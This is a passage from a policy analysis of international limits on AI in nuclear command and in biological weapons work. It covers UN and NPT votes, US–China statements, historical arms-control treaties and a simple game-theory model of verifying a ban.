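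These are good conditions, but two of them conflict. A government accused of hiding a weapons laboratory will demand to know why the software flagged it, and a full explanation might reveal which data or designs are most dangerous. An impartial panel could examine the evidence privately, but the accused government would have to trust the panel. President Trump's promise of a system "that everyone can trust" raises the same problem, because China and Russia are unlikely to accept conclusions from an American model trained on secret American data.

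False alarms about laboratories would also do more damage than false alarms about DNA orders. Suppose that a system scans 5,000 laboratories, finds all five that are secretly making weapons and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would produce about 50 false accusations and five correct ones, with no international inspectors to tell them apart. The United States made a mistake of this kind in 1998, when it destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan partly on the evidence of a soil sample. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, cites the strike as an extreme example of how difficult remote verification is. (He describes the factory as a suspected biological weapons plant, but American officials said at the time that it was making an ingredient for nerve gas.)

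A workable rule would exempt AI used for verification and confine it to a secure computing environment like the one proposed for the most sensitive pathogen data. The model could send alarms but not designs or data, and its operators would limit and record every query. A person would investigate each alarm before anyone stopped an order or accused a government.

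## What governments have agreed to and refused so far

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, or play the decisive part in it. They are the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China, India and Russia. Yet none of the nine voted for the UN resolution that demands human control. Governments' joint statements about AI and biological weapons are much vaguer.

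### Nuclear statements from 2022 to 2024

The main Western promises date from 2022. In June, the British defence ministry promised in its AI policy to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, regardless of how Britain used AI in its strategic systems. The United States, the United Kingdom and France then promised, in a joint paper to members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. In October, the Pentagon promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

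The word "informing" extends this formula to warning and advice, but the formula covers only "critical" actions, and each government decides for itself which actions are critical.

In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the formula at a summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI. China attended but did not endorse the summit's document. On 16 November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, and their governments published separate accounts that both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had accepted human control over that decision but not the wider formula. It may have had other objections to the Seoul document, which covered military AI in general.

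At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither the United States nor China joined the declaration this time, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, explained China's idea of "human-centered" military AI. China's position had hardly changed since Seoul, but the United States had backed away from a process it used to support.

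### How the nuclear-armed states voted on resolution 80/23

Mexico drafted resolution 80/23 with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, which the UN General Assembly lists as the original sponsors. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic record of the Assembly's disarmament committee, Mexico's delegate says that consultations began in July and that the text would cost nothing and create no new process.

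The sponsors had already given up a good deal to win over the nuclear-armed states. Egypt voted for the text but regretted its lost ambition and complained that the nuclear-weapon States had still not supported it, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The final UN General Assembly text still demands human control, but it only "urges" governments to publish matching policies and asks them to share those policies with other countries voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". Read strictly, this request covers only the five nuclear-weapon States, although the demand for human control covers everyone.

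The committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents. They were six nuclear-armed states, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic.

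| State | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The text says too little about AI's potential benefits |
| United Kingdom | Against | Same joint statement |
| France | Against | Same joint statement |
| Russia | Against | Wrong forum, too early, and no agreed definitions of AI or human control |
| Israel | Against | No explanation listed |
| North Korea | Against | No explanation listed |
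| China | Abstained | Similar to the reasons of the states that voted against |
| India | Abstained | Unclear concepts, possible benefits, and a wish not to stigmatise a whole technology |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Leaves out nuclear risks of AI beyond command systems, and differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose |

China's and Pakistan's reasons are taken from Mennesson and Harjani's summary. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists no explanation from Israel or North Korea. It would be hard for Israel to explain how it controls nuclear weapons because it has never confirmed that it has them.

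North Korea's silence is more worrying because a law it passed in September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law doesn't specify whether officers or machines would launch the strike, though advance orders to officers seem more likely than a computer-controlled launch. Still, of the nine nuclear-armed governments, North Korea's has come closest to announcing an automatic retaliation system, known as a "dead hand".

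France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three Western governments, repeats the 2022 formula almost word for word and calls it a "long-standing commitment". This matters most for the United States, because it shows that the Trump administration still stood by the formula in October 2025. But a diplomat's statement doesn't bind the Pentagon, so it doesn't show whether the Biden administration's 2024 framework still applies.

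India's delegate was equally clear about the principle, telling the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by two analysts at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, since its political leaders keep firm control of the weapons. But the paper also calls for India to upgrade its command systems, and warns against "doctrinal rigidity" while its rivals adopt AI.

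### Why they opposed a demand for human control

The complaint about AI's benefits is accurate but doesn't explain the Western votes. The resolution's preamble mentions that AI could help verify disarmament, but the text never mentions that AI might prevent false alarms. Australia and Switzerland noticed the same imbalance and still voted yes. Australia wanted more about AI's opportunities, and Switzerland thought the text could have made more of how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. The resolution also doesn't forbid any use of AI in early warning as long as people keep control, so a government could have supported it and still bought AI software for that purpose.

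One paragraph of the preamble may have been especially contentious. It lists AI's "inherent technical limitations", including malfunction, intrusion and hallucinations (false outputs that a model presents as fact). The Assembly voted on this paragraph separately and kept it by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions, which was 14 fewer votes in favour than the whole resolution received. Switzerland abstained, objecting that the paragraph mixed up the general risks of digital systems with those specific to AI and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. This is a reasonable criticism. Governments that want to buy AI for their warning systems probably disliked the paragraph more than Switzerland did.

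The resolution's breadth probably mattered more, although the three Western governments didn't mention it. Their formula covers only critical actions, while the resolution covers whole command, control and communications systems. Suppose a program automatically reroutes military messages around a damaged satellite. Under the Western formula, the government can decide that rerouting isn't critical and leave the program as it is, but the resolution would let other countries ask which person oversees it. Since the American system has more than 250 components, and most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, there could be many such questions.

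Nuclear-armed states also see uses for AI in many of the systems that the resolution covers. Alice Saltini's comparison of public discussion in the United States, China and Russia, reproduced by ORF, found interest in all three countries in using AI for early warning, command decisions and targeting. Russian sources also mention using AI to support retaliation planning. The comparison covers discussions rather than deployed systems, but this interest gives governments a motive to keep their promises narrow.

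Russia's delegate argued that without a shared understanding of "artificial intelligence" and "human control", any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations. India made a milder version of the same point. Both are right that the terms are loose, and a rival could use them to accuse almost anyone. But the resolution asks governments to develop common understandings, so the lack of definitions is a better argument for joining the discussion than for refusing it. Russia also uses undefined terms when it assures other governments that human judgment plays a decisive role in its own nuclear forces.

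Russia also objected to the forum. It wanted to discuss AI alongside the rest of the nuclear balance, mainly among the states that have nuclear weapons. This is partly reasonable, because only those states know what their command systems contain. Australia, which supported the resolution, agreed that they are ultimately responsible for managing the risks. But the nuclear-weapon States aren't holding such talks. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. At the NPT conference that spring, the United States, France and the United Kingdom urged all five nuclear-weapon States to begin talks on strategic stability. China's head of disarmament, Sun Xiaobo, had already dismissed a similar American proposal, saying that China had "no interest" in it, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball,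 2026). Leaving the issue to talks among those five could therefore delay it for years.

In a separate vote, eight states opposed even the resolution's last paragraph, which only put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. They may have feared a precedent. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear-armed states wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behavior. ORF's analysts similarly think the major nuclear powers were avoiding future commitments that might limit them. A text that comes back every year can become stricter, and a government that has supported one version has to explain why it rejects the next.

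The United States made a similar argument about a different resolution. In the same session, the Assembly adopted a broader text on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That was a large claim, since the resolution's main practical result was a three-day meeting.

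France and the United Kingdom neither opposed that broader text nor abstained on it, so they can't object to all UN discussion of military AI. They seem to object to other countries setting conditions on nuclear weapons. All six original sponsors of resolution 80/23 belong to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which France, the United Kingdom and the United States firmly reject. The resolution doesn't mention that treaty, but it opens by declaring that only total elimination guarantees safety from nuclear weapons, and it describes human control as necessary until then. By voting yes, the three Western governments would have backed a text that made their own promise of human control part of other countries' argument for disarmament.

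Breadth and precedent therefore explain these votes better than the missing benefits do. The votes also don't show that any of the nine governments wants a machine to launch its weapons.

### The language that disappeared from the NPT draft

The NPT's members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. At the 2026 conference in New York, which ended on 22 May, the first draft referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the fourth revision no longer contained that reference or a passage on reducing the risks from new technologies, including interference with command and control and the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces. A milder reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging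 technologies remained.

The UN's account leaves out who objected. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Tariq Rauf (2026), a former International Atomic Energy Agency official who followed the drafts closely, writes that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command, and that it wanted wording "so hedged as to be meaningless". This is one observer's account, not an official record, but it fits Russia's statement to the Assembly's committee seven months earlier that such commitments were premature. Flatoff and Kimball, however, report that all five nuclear-weapon States worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft, so others may have welcomed the loss of the AI language.

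If Rauf is right, the other four were prepared to accept a reference to human control in an NPT document, although three of them had voted against resolution 80/23 and the fourth had abstained. That would support the view that they objected to the resolution's wording and setting but could accept the principle. Russia would then have blocked the reference at the same conference where it assured other members that human judgment was decisive in its own forces.

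Despite the deletion, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the document to a decision, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. The American delegation said it had been ready to accept the fourth revision, which no longer mentioned human control, but this doesn't mean it would have rejected the first draft for mentioning it.

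The failure also lost other countries a chance to question the five nuclear-weapon States about AI. The final draft would have scheduled structured, in-person discussion of those States' national reports at the next review conference. That conference is in 2031, with a first preparatory meeting in 2028, so the NPT is unlikely to produce an agreed text on AI before the systems now in development enter service.

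### Trump and Xi in Washington and Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, both governments announced they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). As reported, neither measure is specifically about nuclear weapons, but both could help in a nuclear crisis. If either country's AI system mistook an exercise for an attack, a working line between the two militaries might give someone time to point out the mistake. However, the incident channel doesn't restrict what either side may automate.

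The second meeting, on 19 November in Shenzhen, led to a broader claim with less to support it. The next day, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with "SI", or "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. He added that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He didn't mention nuclear weapons in the remarks AsiaOne quotes.

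Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. President Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that China, in its account, called even more generally for keeping AI "always under human control".

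A nuclear launch would be a major military operation, so Bessent's version would cover it if both governments accept his description. His version goes further than the 2024 statement by also covering conventional war. But "involved" is weaker than "control", because an officer who starts a program and watches it work is involved. Nobody has defined "major", and Bessent, the only official to describe the agreement in any detail, runs the Treasury and has no authority over the armed forces.

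The 2024 sentence from Lima is therefore still the most precise statement the United States and China share. It names nuclear weapons, and both governments published it. It would carry more weight if the two current presidents repeated it in writing. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Joint statements about AI and pathogens

China and the United States were also among the 28 countries that, along with the European Union, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023. The declaration expressed particular concern about risks from advanced AI in "cybersecurity and biotechnology" and committed the participants to study the risks and work together on them. It didn't mention pathogens or prohibit governments or companies from doing anything.

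In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that AI could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, making or using chemical or biological weapons. They agreed to work on identifying the thresholds at which risks become severe. China did not sign. The statement does not set hard limits, and it addresses weapons work by terrorists and other private groups, not by states. In a voluntary 2023 code, the G7 had already asked AI developers to test whether their models could make such weapons easier to obtain.

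The military summit in Seoul in September 2024 produced a document covering both subjects. It called for human control over the critical actions leading to the use of nuclear weapons. It also called for governments to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones, but left each government to work out how.

Governments don't seem to disagree much about biological weapons themselves. In the same session in which it split over resolution 80/23, the Assembly adopted its annual resolution on the Biological Weapons Convention without a vote, according to Reaching Critical Will. It did the same with a resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But none of the committee's 63 proposals that year was specifically about AI and biology. That September, President Trump offered an AI system to help enforce the convention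 by catching violations, but his offer put no limit on AI itself.

| Statement | Names nuclear or biological weapons? | What it promises | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, 2022, repeated in 2025 | Nuclear | Human control over critical actions before and during nuclear use | Written |
| Bletchley, 2023 | No, but names biotechnology | Study and cooperation | Written |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Biological | Work on risk thresholds | Written |
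| Seoul military summit, September 2024 | Nuclear, and mass-destruction weapons in general | Human control over critical nuclear actions, and efforts to stop AI spreading such weapons | Written |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Nuclear | Human control over the decision | Written, in two separate accounts |
| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | Neither, as reported | A channel for AI incidents and work on crisis communications | Announced by both governments |
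| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Neither, as reported | A human involved in major military operations | Described aloud by an American official |

Part of the difference in precision comes from the law. Governments can promise to keep a human in charge of using nuclear weapons because they openly possess them and plan for their use. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have given up biological weapons, so a promise of human control over using them would make no sense. A biological promise has to cover an earlier step, such as a model's answers, a DNA order or an experiment, and companies and universities control most of those.

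Governments do run some high-containment laboratories, though. Each government could promise that no AI agent in its laboratories will start an experiment with a dangerous pathogen until a named scientist has approved it. This promise would be as precise as the nuclear ones, and a government could make it alone, as the United Kingdom did with its defence policy of June 2022.

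## Whether a binding ban could be reached and would hold

Many supporters of hard limits want a binding international ban, because a government can drop a pledge that an earlier one made alone. But legal force may matter less than they hope. Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) reviewed attempts to restrict weapons from ancient India to the present, and concluded that legal status had "little to no bearing" on success. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, yet have kept some informal agreements for decades. The comparison is a little unfair, because governments may save formal treaties for the weapons they trust each other least with.

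### Gas, lasers, missile defences and mines

In 1899 European states banned projectiles that spread poison gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied lines. Germany answered protests by pointing out that the ban covered only projectiles. Both sides were soon firing gas shells anyway. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war however an army delivered it. In the Second World War the major powers hardly used gas on the battlefield, although several had stockpiled tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas.

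The rule "no gas" is very clear, but Scharre and Lamberth don't think its clarity was the main reason armies held back. Commanders had learned that gas rarely won battles, and they expected the enemy to retaliate with gas. Japan did use gas against China, which had none to use in return. Syria's government later gassed its own people, even after joining the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons altogether.

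The 1995 ban on blinding lasers has a better record. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, and no army has fielded one. Armies give up little by complying because they may still use lasers to dazzle soldiers temporarily, which has much the same military effect. The drafters also defined the banned weapons by their purpose rather than their technology, so the rule hasn't gone out of date as lasers have improved.

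The 1972 treaty on missile defences was nearly absolute. It let the United States and the Soviet Union protect two sites each, later one, but not their whole territory. Satellites could see the large radars and launchers that a national defence would need. Neither side gave up much at first, since the interceptors of the 1970s couldn't stop a large attack, and the United States closed its only site in 1976. But either side could leave on six months' notice, and the United States gave notice in 2001 because it feared missiles from North Korea and Iran, which had never been parties. The 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles had a similar weakness. Russia complained that it left China free to build them, then tested a forbidden missile, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

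For years, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines was the best argument for hard limits. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use such mines, but the treaty's definition leaves out mines that vehicles set off. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States never joined, but from the 1990s it used the banned mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002.

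After Russia invaded Ukraine, several countries left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) counts this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The rule was as clear as ever, but mines had become more valuable to countries that feared an invasion. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) describes a Russian defensive line of more than 800 kilometres whose minefields helped to blunt Ukraine's 2023 offensive. The human harm also continued, with at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest toll since 2020 (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2026).

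The treaty's exit clause was meant to keep members in during a war, but it probably helped to drive some out beforehand. A member can leave on six months' notice, but not while it is at war. Ukraine was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty, and the other members replied that the treaty does not allow this. Delval and Rogers think Ukraine's neighbours left while they still lawfully could.

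An AI ban with the same clause could prompt withdrawals early in a nuclear crisis, when they would be most alarming. The notice period would also protect rivals less than it does under a mine ban, because a country needs time to make and lay mines but could have launch software ready the day its notice expired.

### Scoring the AI limits

Scharre and Lamberth argue that a ban's success depends on whether it is desirable and feasible. A ban is desirable if states see the weapon as horrible and don't value it much for fighting. It is feasible if the rule is clear, armed forces can follow it, rivals can see whether they do, and only a few states have to agree. They consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a ban. They also find that bans often build on earlier bans, and that these conditions can change with circumstances over time.

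It is easy to overlook whether governments will be able to follow a rule. Under the old law of the sea, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and see its crew to safety. This was hard for submarines, which were easy to ram or shell on the surface and had no room for another ship's crew. Germany mostly obeyed the rule at the start of both world wars but gave up within months. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A rule requiring a president to give AI advice "meaningful" review could fail in the same way, because governments might accept it sincerely and then find that seven minutes isn't long enough.

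The table shows how four possible limits score on these conditions. The scores are judgments, and it is much easier to explain why a ban succeeded than to predict whether one will.

| Condition | No AI launch decisions | No AI advice on nuclear use | No AI-run pathogen experiments without approval | No models that can help make a pandemic pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States give up little | Yes, if their forces can survive a first strike | No | Yes | No, since vaccine research needs similar skills |
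| People see the use as horrible | Yes | Hardly | Partly | Yes |
| The line is clear | Yes, if it names the result | No | Fairly | No |
| Those bound can comply | Yes | Doubtful in a fast crisis | Yes | Not for models already published |
| Others can check | Hardly | Almost never | At home, but rarely abroad | For companies, but not secret state projects |
| Few have to agree | Nine states | Nine states | Every country with such laboratories | A few countries now, probably more later |

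The launch ban does well on every criterion except verification. Scharre and Lamberth expect that a rival probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command. The wording would also need care, because "no AI" is much vaguer than "no gas". Scharre and Lamberth recommend that bans on new technology focus on what a weapon is for, since nobody can predict the technical details. A rule that no machine may decide to use nuclear weapons follows that advice, and it would cover rule-based systems such as Russia's Perimeter as well as trained models.

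A ban on AI advice fails almost every test. It resembles the submarine rules more than the gas ban because it would have to allow some uses of a valuable tool and forbid others that look much the same.

In biology, the approval rule for AI agents has good prospects because it would place very little burden on laboratories. The limit on what models can do has strong public appeal, and only a few governments would have to agree to it because so few countries host the leading developers, but it has little else in its favour. If the technology spreads, more governments would have to agree.

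Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, partly because AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. They point instead to measures that build confidence through openness. Péczeli (2024) similarly wants arms control to manage competition in new technologies rather than limit their development. These are good reasons to be wary of a treaty that limits models' capabilities. They count for much less against a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, because that ban would make as much sense for a very good model as for a poor one.

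### An illustrative game

A simple game with illustrative payoffs shows how much verification a ban needs. In each round, say a year, two states each decide whether to keep the ban. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that state gets 4 and the other gets 0. Once either state detects cheating, both break the ban for good.

Cheating once gains a state 1 (4 − 3). If its rival notices, it loses 2 in every later round (3 − 1). Suppose that states value each round at 0.9 of the one before. All the later rounds together are then worth 9 times a single round (0.9 + 0.81 + …), so detection costs 18. Restraint holds if

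detection chance × 18 ≥ 1,

which means a chance of at least 6% per round. If states value the next round at only 0.5 of this one, the later rounds are worth just 1, detection costs 2, and the chance has to be at least 50%.

A government might give less weight to the future because it expects war soon or doubts that the agreement will last. A ban that holds in peacetime can therefore fail in a crisis even if the inspections stay the same. Something similar happened to the mine ban, although the countries on Russia's border that left did so openly instead of cheating.

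Changing the assumptions changes the answer a good deal.

| Version of the game | Detection needed if the next round is worth 0.9 | If it is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 6% | 50% |
| Honest states face a 5% chance of false accusation each round, which also ends the ban | 13% | 58% |
| Cheating alone pays 7 | 22% | No chance is high enough |
| Automation costs the state that adopts it 2 per round | None | None |

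In the earlier example, inspectors who visit 5 of 45 launch centres had at best an 11% chance of catching a single violation. That is enough for a ban to hold in the basic game with a discount factor of 0.9, but the chance fell to 2% when the software was well disguised, which is too low.

False accusations do more damage than the table suggests. If each round carries a 5% chance of a false accusation that ends the ban, two states that never cheat have only a 60% chance of keeping it for ten rounds (0.95¹⁰). A real agreement would need a way to investigate accusations before any state abandoned the ban.

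The row where the gain from cheating is 7 roughly represents AI advice, which commanders believe will help them win. If they also expect a war soon, even certain detection wouldn't stop them from cheating.

The last row describes a state that would rather keep humans in charge whatever its rival does. Suppose a machine able to launch on its own could react to a false alarm, and this danger lowers its owner's payoff by 2 in every round. If the rival keeps humans in charge, the state gets 3 by doing the same and 2 by automating (4 − 2). If the rival automates, the state gets 0 by keeping humans in charge and −1 by automating (1 − 2). Keeping humans in charge is better in both cases, so the ban needs no detection. Any reduction greater than 1 gives the same result.

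An agreement can still help such states, since each gets 3 when its rival also keeps humans in charge and 0 when it doesn't.

The United States can rely on its submarines to retaliate after a first strike. North Korea has far fewer forces that could survive one, and its leaders fear being killed before they can order a response. They might decide that automatic retaliation is worth the danger. The argument that a launch ban enforces itself is therefore strongest for the governments already least likely to automate launches.

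The argument is stronger for AI-run experiments, because the approval rule also protects the laboratory that follows it. A sensible government would want the rule even if no other country had it. Limits on what models can do are closer to the basic game, because a company that ignores them may win customers from one that follows them.

### Pledges, a US–China deal, five-power talks or a treaty

Parallel national pledges are the quickest route because they require no negotiation. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states have already made some version of the nuclear pledge. Pledges can also lead to treaties. The United States renounced the hostile use of environmental modification in 1972, and a treaty banning it followed in 1977. Without any agreement, the Cold War powers held back from racing to build anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. But pledges are easy to withdraw, and the current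 ones are worded differently. If the six governments adopted the same wording and wrote it into their own laws, they would fix much of this without a treaty.

Only two governments would have to sign an agreement between the United States and China, and both have already published the same sentence about human control. Scher and colleagues propose a similar structure for halting the development of superintelligence, a much larger goal. The United States and China would lead, and other countries would join because of the two countries' influence, in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under the threat of sanctions. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose doesn't exist yet.

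An agreement between the United States and China would suit biology better than nuclear weapons. The two countries develop most of the leading AI models, so together they could limit what most of the best models will do. They have much less influence over Russia's nuclear command, and heavy sanctions haven't made Russia give up its war in Ukraine. The treaties on missile defences and intermediate-range missiles both suffered from leaving out countries that one side worried about. A two-country ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons might hold up better, because neither country would gain much by automating its own forces in response to a third country doing so.

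Talks among the five nuclear-weapon States would bring in Russia, the United Kingdom and France. In January 2022, seven weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the five jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. But China has turned down talks on strategic stability, and by one account Russia blocked a reference to human control in 2026. The format also leaves out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. It is probably the best place to agree on definitions, but it is unlikely to produce a ban soon.

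The most ambitious route is a treaty open to everyone. In July 2026, more than 200 people met at the Vatican, including Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders and experts from three leading AI companies, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). Their Rome Declaration, published as the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that people keep meaningful control.

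"Reckless" is a poor word for a treaty because every government thinks its own integration of AI is careful, so all nine nuclear-armed states could sign and change nothing. The Declaration's previous sentence, that the final decision to launch "should never be made by an automated system", would make a much better treaty article. The participants also asked for a way to slow the development of leading AI models and for the elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed time. They may be right about both, but a government that wants only the launch rule would have to separate it from the rest. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, calls the text a useful starting point whose value depends on what governments do next.

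Supporters could try to repeat the method that produced the landmine ban. Talks on mines had stalled in a forum where any state could block agreement, so in October 1996 Canada invited willing governments to return in fourteen months and sign a treaty. In December 1997, 122 did. But many of those governments had mines to destroy, whereas only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a treaty signed only by the others wouldn't change any launch system.

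A ban might create a stigma even among states that do not join it, as the mine ban treaty did for American forces until Defense Secretary Hegseth loosened the policy on mines in December 2025. Most nuclear-armed states, though, already accept that AI should not make launch decisions, and they would probably ignore a ban on its use in warning and advice, as they have ignored the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

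The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025. Several preferred to apply the existing biological, chemical and nuclear treaties to AI through court rulings, because a new treaty might be weaker. This would work well enough against a government that used AI to design a biological weapon, which is already illegal. It would be hard to apply the treaties to a company whose model could help a customer do so, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons and doesn't cover the ability to explain them. Participants broadly agreed that smaller steps, such as conditions in government purchasing and model laws that countries can adapt, were more practical than waiting for a new treaty. Those steps suit biology better than nuclear command.

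### Whether a narrow ban leads to a wider one

A ban on AI launch decisions could be a first step towards limits on AI advice, or governments could use it to claim that they have dealt with the problem. History has examples of both. As an example of the first, the old taboo on poison led to the gas ban of 1925 and then to the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. The demining charity MAG (2026) also credits the mine ban with inspiring the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area.

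With nuclear testing, by contrast, a partial ban removed much of the pressure for a complete one. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which largely ended the radioactive fallout that had frightened the public. The two superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. The 1963 treaty's preamble had promised continued work towards a complete ban, but one wasn't ready for signature until 1996, and it still hasn't entered into force. This suggests that a promise of further talks is not enough to turn a partial ban into a complete one.

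A launch ban carries the same risk, since it would address the most frightening use of AI and leave the more likely dangers unaddressed, but it is probably still worth having. Suppose that a wide ban would do three times as much good as a narrow one, and that negotiators have a 50% chance of getting the narrow one. Even if the narrow ban ruled out the wide one, it would be the better choice unless the wide one had more than a 17% chance (0.5 ÷ 3). None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the UN's broad demand for human control, so a wide ban's chance looks much lower. Negotiators could reduce the risk by requiring regular reports on AI in warning and advice from the start, which would keep those uses under discussion.

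### Whether to join the nuclear and biological limits

Putting both limits in one treaty has some appeal. A campaign against letting AI cause mass death is easier to explain than two technical negotiations, and a government that cares about one limit might accept the other in exchange.

The closest precedent is discouraging. In 1922 five naval powers signed a treaty that combined a ban on poison gas with rules for submarines. France disliked the submarine rules and never ratified the treaty, so neither the rules nor the gas ban took effect. Three years later, governments put the gas ban into the Geneva Protocol without the submarine rules, and this time it took effect. They also added a ban on bacteriological weapons, which caused little trouble because hardly any army had them. They later covered biological and chemical weapons in separate treaties, and finished the biological one 21 years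 before the chemical one.

Adding a second subject therefore seems to work when it requires the parties to give up almost nothing. Limits on biological models would place a considerable burden on AI companies and vaccine researchers, and the people who would have to obey them have nothing to do with nuclear command. Under a joint treaty, opponents of either limit could also block both. A short political statement could reasonably include both limits, but the binding rules would have a better chance in separate treaties.
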